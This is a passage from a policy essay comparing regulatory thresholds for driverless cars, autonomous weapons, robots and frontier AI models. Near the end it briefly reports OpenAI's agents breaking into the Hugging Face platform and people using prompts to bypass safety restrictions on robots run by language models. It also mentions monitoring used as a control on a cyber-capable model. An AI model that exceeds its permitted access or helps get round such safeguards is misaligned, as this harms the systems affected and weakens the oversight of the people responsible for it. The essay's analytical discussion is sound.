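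The regulation has two advantages over the European machinery rules for learned components. First, it applies whether or not software is "self-evolving", so a maker could hardly avoid it by freezing its model. Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Second, it covers the whole driving task, not just the safety functions. Separating the two would make little sense in a car, because steering well is most of what keeps people safe.

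The main weakness of this approach is that the maker writes the safety case. Any hazard the maker never thought of will be missing from it, and an auditor may not think of it either. Monitoring in use is meant to catch such gaps, but only after the cars are on the road. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

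The rules for parts remain in force alongside the new ones. Many of the old rules assumed that someone would be sitting behind a steering wheel, so the negotiators prepared 93 amendments to make them also work for cars without one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest body of evidence on how driverless cars perform. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (about 182 instead of 1,023), and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58).

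| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and includes them whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo adjusts these figures by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and by raising them to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

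The second adjustment has a limited effect on the result. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The choice of benchmark matters about as much. Waymo's rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so the size of the reduction depends a good deal on where the cars drive.

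IIHS made its own comparison, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and judged which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is good evidence that the company didn't produce its result by choosing a convenient method. The result for all reportable crashes varied more by city, with 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate how often their cars crash.

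However, the comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, whereas the British standard refers to careful and competent drivers. Waymo has a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver for simulations, but says it lacks the mileage data to work out such a driver's crash rate. This may not matter much, because careful drivers would have to crash less than 18% as often as drivers in general to match Waymo's rate.

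Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. Even if there had been no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would only show that Waymo's rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and the overall US rate is roughly one. The comparison is also limited because Waymo's cities get little snow and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

The figures also pool every version of the software since the service began. Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles. It would have about 7 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, and about 10 at a rate 50% higher. But a release with the average rate would have 10 or more by chance about one time in seven, so the regulator could not tell from 10 crashes whether the release was worse than average. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish whether a release is safe enough. It decides that beforehand with its own safety case,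 and uses the statistics as a later check.

### The California freeway bar

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them because its cars had been driving into roadworks, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company resumed freeway rides later in the year.

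On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter describes both events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states as well. It says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing.

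Two more recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes in the federal filing and reports that Waymo had no final fix for them.

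The bar is consistent with the crash record. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers there. Entering a closed lane also doesn't add to the injury count unless someone is hurt. Even ten more injury crashes would lower the reduction only from 82% to 81%, so road crews have good reason not to be reassured by the average.

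If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but cars that run the same software may all misread it, as three seem to have done near Burlingame. Shared software also means that one good update corrects every car. But the cars went on entering closed lanes after the June recall, so either the first remedy did not work or it did not cover the later closures.

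The DMV responded by removing freeways from the cars' operating domain. It could do this without knowing why the software failed, and it left in place the city service, for which the evidence is strong. It could not have barred the cars from roadworks alone, because they were failing to recognise roadworks. Freeways are mapped, so the cars can reliably avoid them. The restriction is broader than necessary, since most freeway miles have no closures, but anyone can check whether Waymo is complying.

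Besides causing lost business, the freeway ban moves cars onto city streets, which usually have more injury crashes per mile, so it might even lead to a few more injuries overall. The DMV seems to have judged that this matters less than the danger to workers standing in a lane they believe to be closed. This seems reasonable, given two rounds of the same failure and no finished fix.

Before reopening the freeways to driverless cars, the DMV wants proof that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not set a date. Waymo can collect some of the evidence in the meantime because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

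Narrowing the domain would not prevent the failure behind the other recall. Police officers direct traffic by hand after a crash or a power cut, at ordinary junctions that nobody can identify in advance. The DMV could eliminate that risk only by taking the cars off the streets, so it has to depend on Waymo's software update.

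## Autonomous weapons: function, size and predictability

Good performance can't be the main test for weapons because, unlike a car that hits a pedestrian, a weapon that kills a soldier may have worked as its makers intended. Governments, humanitarian organisations and researchers have instead proposed thresholds for autonomous weapons based on what the weapon does without a person, how big it is, and whether people can predict its effects.

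Three invented but typical weapons help to compare these thresholds:

- A missile-defence gun on a warship tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers the last 3 km in 10 seconds, so the crew switch the gun on and let it fire by itself.
- A *loitering munition* is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one weighs 15 kg and can destroy a tank.
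- A small drone weighs 1 kg and carries a camera and an explosive charge. It has a learned target recogniser, a network that engineers trained on images to pick out soldiers.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the same test, defining an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this definition is unchanged since 2012, except that the department has removed the word "human" before "operator".

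This is a capability-based threshold that, like the machine-learning items on the European machinery list, defines a function without setting a performance level.

The missile-defence gun is autonomous under the directive even if an operator can stop it at any moment. The other two weapons can be either autonomous or semi-autonomous. The directive defines a weapon as *semi-autonomous* if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous if a crew send it after four tanks they have seen on a road, but autonomous if they send it to attack any tank of that model within 10 km. The hardware is the same in both cases, and much of the software may be too.

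The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before the military starts using them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals. Supervised weapons don't need them either if they protect crewed ships or staffed bases from sudden attacks and target equipment rather than people, so the missile-defence gun is exempt.

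The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only if they target equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The obvious objection to a functional threshold is that it covers defensive guns that few people want to restrict. The US Department of Defense addresses this with exemptions based on who or what the weapon fires at, what it protects and whether a person supervises it. The department evidently doesn't consider autonomy alone a good measure of danger.

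Gubrud (2015) objects that the threshold is also under-inclusive, because weapons meant to kill people can avoid the review if they count as semi-autonomous. A defender of the directive can reply that a person has chosen every target of such a weapon and can answer for the choice. That reply weakens as software does more of the choosing. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack, so the weapon still meets the definition if the operator taps "yes" on every target the software suggests.

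IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post, states that an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces find almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would cover both a single team working at that pace, which would hardly have had time to look at each picture, and twenty teams working in parallel, which would have had almost half an hour for each target.

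An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, criticises talk of humans "in the loop" for implying continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, for example. The essay argues that the judgement of the person who authorises force before deployment is what counts. But the longer and farther a weapon searches, the less that judgement covers. A shell lands within a minute or so at a place the crew chose, whereas a munition that circles for three hours may strike somewhere the crew never considered, after a column of refugees has moved into the area.

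### A minimum size or payload

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues are associated with a design-based alternative, which would set a minimum size or payload to rule out small anti-personnel weapons. Russell's main worry is scale. If nobody has to steer the weapons, the number a group can launch depends on how many it can buy and transport rather than how many operators it has.

If the minimum weight were 10 kg, for example, a truck that carries 10 tonnes could hold at most 1,000 weapons, instead of 10,000 drones weighing 1 kg each. Heavier weapons also cost more and are easier to see and shoot down.

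Payload is also a proxy for the intended target. A charge too small to damage a vehicle is useful mainly against people, so requiring a minimum payload would rule out many anti-personnel weapons without anyone having to determine what their recognition software was trained to detect.

A minimum size for autonomous weapons would ban the lightest ones because an attacker can use them in large numbers. Civilian drone rules, by contrast, place the fewest requirements on the lightest drones because those would hit a person with the least force.

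This rule would allow the missile-defence gun and the 15 kg munition but ban the small drone. A maker could try to evade the limit by adding ballast, but this matters less than evasion of most thresholds because the rule is meant to make drones harder to transport in large numbers, and ballast does that too. A large aircraft that releases hundreds of small drones would be a more serious evasion, so the limit would have to apply to each drone separately.

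Deciding which weapons the minimum weight should cover is harder. If it covers only autonomous weapons, the rule is much less simple, because an inspector who finds a 1 kg armed drone still has to establish whether it selects its own targets. Anyone with a scale could check a rule that covered all small armed drones, but it would also ban the ones that soldiers steer by hand, and armies that rely on those would be unlikely to agree.

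A minimum size would also allow large autonomous weapons, which can kill civilians too. Its supporters can answer that it is meant to prevent mass attacks on people and that separate rules can address other harms. One such rule could be based on the target. The ICRC (2026) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature". This category includes tanks but not houses that soldiers are using.

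This proposal is more closely related to the harm than a payload limit because it concerns people directly, but it is much harder to check. Engineers can retrain a recogniser to look for soldiers instead of tanks without changing the drone's appearance or weight.

### Effects that nobody can predict

The ICRC also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that governments have been working on in the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), contains a similar idea. Its 18 December 2025 version prohibits the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances.

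The last condition matters, because the same weapon can be predictable in one place and unpredictable in another. Suppose the loitering munition has a 0.1% chance of mistaking any civilian vehicle it sees for a tank, that these errors are independent, and that there are 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. If it searches 100 km², it sees 500 of them, and the chance that it mistakes at least one for a tank is

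1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the crew restrict the weapon to 4 km², it encounters 20 vehicles and the chance falls to about 2%. Over a desert with no traffic, the chance would be close to zero. Under the rolling text, states would therefore limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.

The calculation depends on the 0.1% figure, which is hard to establish for a learned recogniser. Learned robot models that succeed almost every time in one setting can fail most of the time after somebody moves the camera. In war, the enemy deliberately changes the conditions with nets, paint and decoys. The American directive therefore requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries". It also requires evidence that the military can quickly reprogram AI systems with new data. These two requirements conflict to some extent, because earlier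 trials do not cover a retrained recogniser. The directive requires further testing after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms change too much for the earlier approval to cover them.

One objection is that predictability is a matter of degree, and neither the ICRC nor the rolling text sets a numerical threshold. In Kaplow's terms, the criterion is a standard rather than a rule. Supporters can fairly reply that the laws of war already work this way, since commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage without a treaty formula. However, the state that wants to use the weapon is also the first to judge whether its effects are predictable enough.

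A weapon can do terrible harm even when its effects are predictable, as with a drone that reliably finds and kills every person in a crowd. The rolling text covers that case with a separate ban on attacking civilians.

China has proposed a much narrower ban. Its 2022 working paper, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* analyses, lists five traits of unacceptable weapons:

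- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They evolve, which means that they learn by themselves from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

Under China's proposal, a weapon is unacceptable, and therefore banned, only if it has all five traits. A drone that killed indiscriminately and taught itself new tactics would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch. The Lieber Institute argues that this leaves considerable scope for autonomy. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so they would give up little under the ban. Chinese delegates have replied that the definition isn't narrow, because rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons without any human oversight.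 China would also require "appropriate" human involvement in weapons outside the ban.

The trait of evolution raises the same problem as "self-evolving behaviour" in European machinery law. The small drone's recogniser does not learn from its surroundings, because its parameters are frozen, but nobody can fully foresee what it will mistake for a soldier. "Beyond human expectations" is also an odd test, since it depends on how much the developers expected. The rolling text has a similar gap. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", but an army would probably comply even if its technicians installed retrained recognisers every morning.

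The table applies each threshold to the three weapons.

| Threshold | Missile-defence gun | 15 kg loitering munition | 1 kg drone with learned recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects its own targets (US directive) | Yes, but exempt from senior review | Depends on its orders | Depends on who picks the target |
| Weighs less than 10 kg (illustrative minimum) | No | No | Yes |
| Targets people directly (ICRC) | No | No, if used only against tanks | Yes |
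| Has effects nobody can anticipate and limit (rolling text) | Probably not | Depends on the area and time | Quite possibly |
| Has all five Chinese traits | No | No | No |

### Updates and verification

Suppose an army owns 500 small armed drones that soldiers steer by radio. Target-recognition software on each drone marks possible targets in the video, and the operator chooses one and orders the attack. When the enemy starts jamming the radio link, the army installs an update that lets the software select and attack targets without an operator. The update turns the drones into autonomous weapons, although their airframe, camera, computer and explosive stay the same.

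The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version has no such clause, but it still treats a drone that can select new targets after losing communications as autonomous. An autonomous weapon converted from a non-autonomous one needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Commanders also need approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption.

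Such rules can work inside a single military, which has access to its own software and can discipline people who change it, but they are much harder to apply between rival states. An inspector who counts, weighs and photographs the 500 drones will get the same results before and after the update. Reading the software would not help much either, because the army could install the old version before the visit and restore the new one afterwards. Even an attack may not show whether the drone or its operator selected the target. A drone that hits a truck after losing its radio link may have selected the truck itself, or may have followed one that the operator selected earlier.

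Sceptics can argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrain only the states that choose to obey it. One reasonable reply is that treaties can influence armies without inspections. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and it belongs to the same convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. The comparison is a little too favourable, though, because a blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas an autonomous mode can be a few megabytes of software on an ordinary drone. Another reasonable reply is that a ban would make it harder for companies to sell autonomous weapons openly and for armies to train soldiers to use them.

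The other reply is that states could verify individual attacks instead of counting weapons. If each drone kept a tamper-resistant record of who selected each target and when, investigators could examine it after a suspicious strike. States would have to keep these records and hand them over, and a state that had broken the rules would have a strong reason to refuse.

A size limit avoids much of this problem because an update does not change a drone's weight. But an inspector still has to identify which drones are weapons, and a soldier can quickly attach explosives to a civilian drone.

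### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so in practice every party has a veto. From 2024 to 2026, the expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings on the rolling text under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

The December 2025 version uses a functional threshold, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters in advance, so the definition would cover the munition sent to attack any tank of a certain model. The draft also allows certain types of weapon to be excluded later, and the missile-defence gun would be an obvious candidate.

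The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* calls the lack of an agreed definition a persistent obstacle to progress. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because the group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that includes a description of these weapons. However, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed continuing disagreement in the United States about what "autonomous weapons" means.

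The group reached consensus only after heavy cuts to its report. According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that ethical considerations play a part in their use, and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The report also lost its references to explainability and to traceability, which would have supported the kind of attack records described above. The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December version, so delegates must have added them during 2026 before removing them.

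The report retains part of the predictability criterion. According to the chair's presentation, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report also still requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it falls short of the progress the group had made.

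The United States objected in Geneva to several things that its own directive requires. The directive calls for reliable, traceable AI and for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) also notes the similarity. A likely explanation is that the American government can waive or rewrite its own directive but not a treaty. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not released a new version by late September.

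At a preparatory meeting in September and at the review conference in November, states took positions that had changed little:

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough; autonomous weapons have advantages; each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| United States | Voluntary norms rather than treaty prohibitions |
| China | More rules for new technology, and a next step acceptable to everyone |
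| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report and keeps the consensus |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |

Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to limit. Precise weapons might kill fewer bystanders than artillery does, but that supports allowing only the weapons that achieve this, and states could still limit the rest. Most governments at the conference replied that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

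Support for a treaty had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a rise to more than 70 states, from the 42 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

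The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters gradually reduced the protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the draft offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

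The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States can still block any threshold they dislike, including the functional one that the group has already agreed on.

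Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Russia considers other forums counterproductive, but willing states could adopt a stricter treaty without Russian or American consent. That treaty might even include a minimum size or a ban on targeting people. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

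## Proposals to classify robots by autonomy and capability

The Foundation for American Innovation, which criticised the two bills in Congress for defining robots by shape, has drafted alternative definitions for legislators to copy into bills. The foundation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) gives every robot two labels, one for its body and one for its control system. Legislators can combine any body label with any control system label.

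### Bodies and control systems

The first axis is the robot's form. Manipulation robots position a tool using a chain of joints (articulated), several arms that share one tool (parallel), or straight rails (Cartesian). Mobile robots move on two legs, more than two legs, or wheels or tracks. A robot that does both is a mobile manipulation robot. The foundation leaves out drones, road vehicles and swimming robots.

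These definitions avoid some of the problems with the GUARD Act. A "quadrupedal robot" is any robot with more than two legs, so a six-legged robot counts. A two-armed robot on wheels is a mobile manipulation robot, whether or not it resembles a person. The foundation advises against using "humanoids", "cobots" or "industrial robots" as regulatory categories, because people use these terms too loosely. Its own broad categories can still cover too much. Manipulation robots include Cartesian robots, and most 3D printers are Cartesian robots, so a bill on manipulation robots would cover a hobbyist's printer unless its drafters chose a narrower term.

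The second axis is autonomy. The foundation divides a robot's work into motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement, such as bending an elbow. An action is a series of motions that accomplishes something, such as picking up a plate. A task is a series of actions that achieves a goal, such as loading a dishwasher. The level of autonomy depends on whether a person or the robot breaks tasks into actions and actions into motions.

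| Control system | Who plans the motions | Who plans the actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A person | A person | A welding arm on a fixed path, or a robot under remote control |
| Low-autonomy | The control system | A person, in advance | An arm that finds parts with a camera and puts them in a box |
| High-autonomy | The control system | The control system | A robot that works out how to load a dishwasher |

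A non-autonomous arm reaching for a plate will miss if someone has moved the plate 10 cm. A low-autonomy arm will find the plate but can only follow the sequences its programmers wrote. A high-autonomy robot can decide to move a pan out of the way first without being told to.

The Foundation for American Innovation had little earlier work to build on. It notes in its companion essay that ISO 8373, the standard vocabulary for robots, suggests only that people judge autonomy by the quality of a robot's decisions and its independence from humans.

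The levels don't depend on how engineers produced the software. A hand-written program that searches for its own sequence of actions is high-autonomy, while a learned component that only finds the edge of a plate can be part of a low-autonomy system. A vision-language-action model is hard to classify by inspection because it has no separate part that plans actions. An inspector would have to give the robot an unfamiliar task and see whether it works out the steps.

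Walking robots are also hard to classify by autonomy. A two-legged robot that a person steers with a joystick seems non-autonomous, but if it stumbles and takes an extra step to recover, it makes a motion that the person did not choose, which arguably makes it low-autonomy.

### Three ways to scope a bill

Autonomy belongs to the control system, not the body, so the foundation offers drafters three kinds of wording. A bill can cover a robot *operating under* a high-autonomy control system, a robot *capable of running* such a system, or the control system alone.

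Suppose a company sells a two-armed robot on wheels with a powerful graphics processor. At first, its software follows twelve written sequences, such as carrying a tray from a kitchen to a table. A year later, an update installs a learned policy that plans its own actions. The company also sells a cheaper version with the same body and a small computer, which receives its plans over the internet from a model in a data centre. This is feasible because planning tolerates delays and only motion control strictly needs an onboard computer, as the foundation notes.

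| Robot | Operating under a high-autonomy system | Capable of running one | The software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | No | Yes | Nothing to cover |
| After the update | Yes | Yes | Covers the new policy |
| Cheaper version, planning in the cloud | Yes | Unclear | Covers the model in the data centre |

The first wording classifies a robot by what it does, which suits rules meant to prevent accidents. However, an owner could become subject to the law by accepting an update, and a customs officer could not classify the robot by looking at it.

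The second wording is a design-based threshold on the robot's computer. It covers the robot from the day of sale, whatever software it runs, so it suits import rules. It also covers a robot whose owner never installs the update. A bigger problem is that the wording, read literally, excludes the cheaper version because its small computer can't run the planning model, even though that robot behaves just like the expensive one. If "capable of running" includes running over a network, almost any robot with Wi-Fi qualifies.

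The third wording puts the duties on the software developer, whichever robot uses the software. It is hard to apply to general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which can plan a robot's actions, because the same model might be a robot control system for one customer and an office assistant for another.

### Autonomy and danger

A robot's autonomy level describes whether a person or the robot does the planning, but it doesn't measure how much harm the robot can do. An arm that moves engine blocks along a scripted path is non-autonomous, but it can kill anyone who steps in its way. A 1 kg desk robot that decides how to tidy pencils is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. SAE levels for cars have the same limitation.

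More autonomy does not always make a robot more dangerous, even when its body stays the same. A low-autonomy arm with a camera can steer around a worker whom an arm following a fixed script would hit. A robot at the next level, which plans its own actions, is more worrying because it may pick up objects that nobody considered in the risk assessment.

Autonomy is a much better guide to whether anyone can list the robot's actions in advance. An assessor can watch all twelve written sequences in an afternoon. Suppose the updated robot has 20 basic skills and can chain any five of them, repeats included:

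20⁵ = 3,200,000 sequences

Watching them all would take six years at one minute each. A regulator could therefore use the autonomy level to decide what kind of evidence to require. For a low-autonomy robot, the maker can go through the list. For a high-autonomy robot, somebody has to test what it can do and how reliably, and decide which results are bad enough to trigger further duties.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

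AI developers have faced this problem with their general-purpose models, and several have published policies for dealing with it. These policies usually have four parts:

1. A *threat model* describes how the AI model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping criminals break into a power company.
2. A *capability threshold* specifies the ability that would make this a serious concern.
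3. An *evaluation* tests whether the model has that ability.
4. *Safeguards* apply if it does, or if the developer can't rule it out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such policies "if-then commitments".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels of capability. High covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers models that could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

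On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations of its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

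OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring it uses as a safeguard adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. So a capability threshold can change what a company does, even when the company set the threshold itself.

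Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the Anthropic website still listed as current on 2 December, contains one of the few numerical thresholds. One way to cross its threshold for automated AI research is to double the rate of AI progress. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the speed-up, which is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. The policy names robotics among the fields where automated research could be dangerous, but Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now.

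Most thresholds are much vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Eight scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None scored above 10% on measurable targets for released models' safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users bypass them. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, not their behaviour, and some companies have since revised their policies.

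The thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm it would cause. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

A company that sets its own threshold has an incentive not to find that it has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped what was in effect a promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company justified this partly by saying that burdensome consequences had discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed. They accept much of its reasoning but warn that the company still largely evaluates itself.

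### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers have mostly used a simpler measure, *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

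Training compute resembles a machine's weight. It describes how developers made the model, not what the model does, and they can calculate it before training starts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare it with two alternatives:

| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Only loosely related to risk | A first filter for closer scrutiny |
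| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Leaves out who uses the model and how society defends itself | The main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds |

Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers support such figures by analysing parts and circuits, because trials alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. They can't analyse a learned component part by part, so a capability threshold is often the best option regulators have.

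A compute threshold would be a poor filter for robots. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text or image data. CogACT2, the vision-language-action model with 2.4 billion parameters, would reach the European threshold only after

10²⁵ / (6 × 2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 700 trillion tokens

That is far more data than anyone is likely to use for a model of that size. A small policy can still control a heavy robot arm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly notes that a specialised system can have dangerous abilities while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI, including AI in robots, by capability rather than by a fixed limit on compute or parameters, which avoids excluding small models.

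### What would carry over to robots

The threat models would differ from those of developers, who worry about model-assisted weapons and cyberattacks that are rare or have not happened yet. Household injuries are common, so a regulator could start with the hospital records that Jindal and colleagues used and list the abilities involved, such as carrying hot liquids, using blades, handling medicines and lifting a person. The regulator should also consider deliberate misuse, since Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people used prompts to bypass the safety restrictions of robots run by language models.

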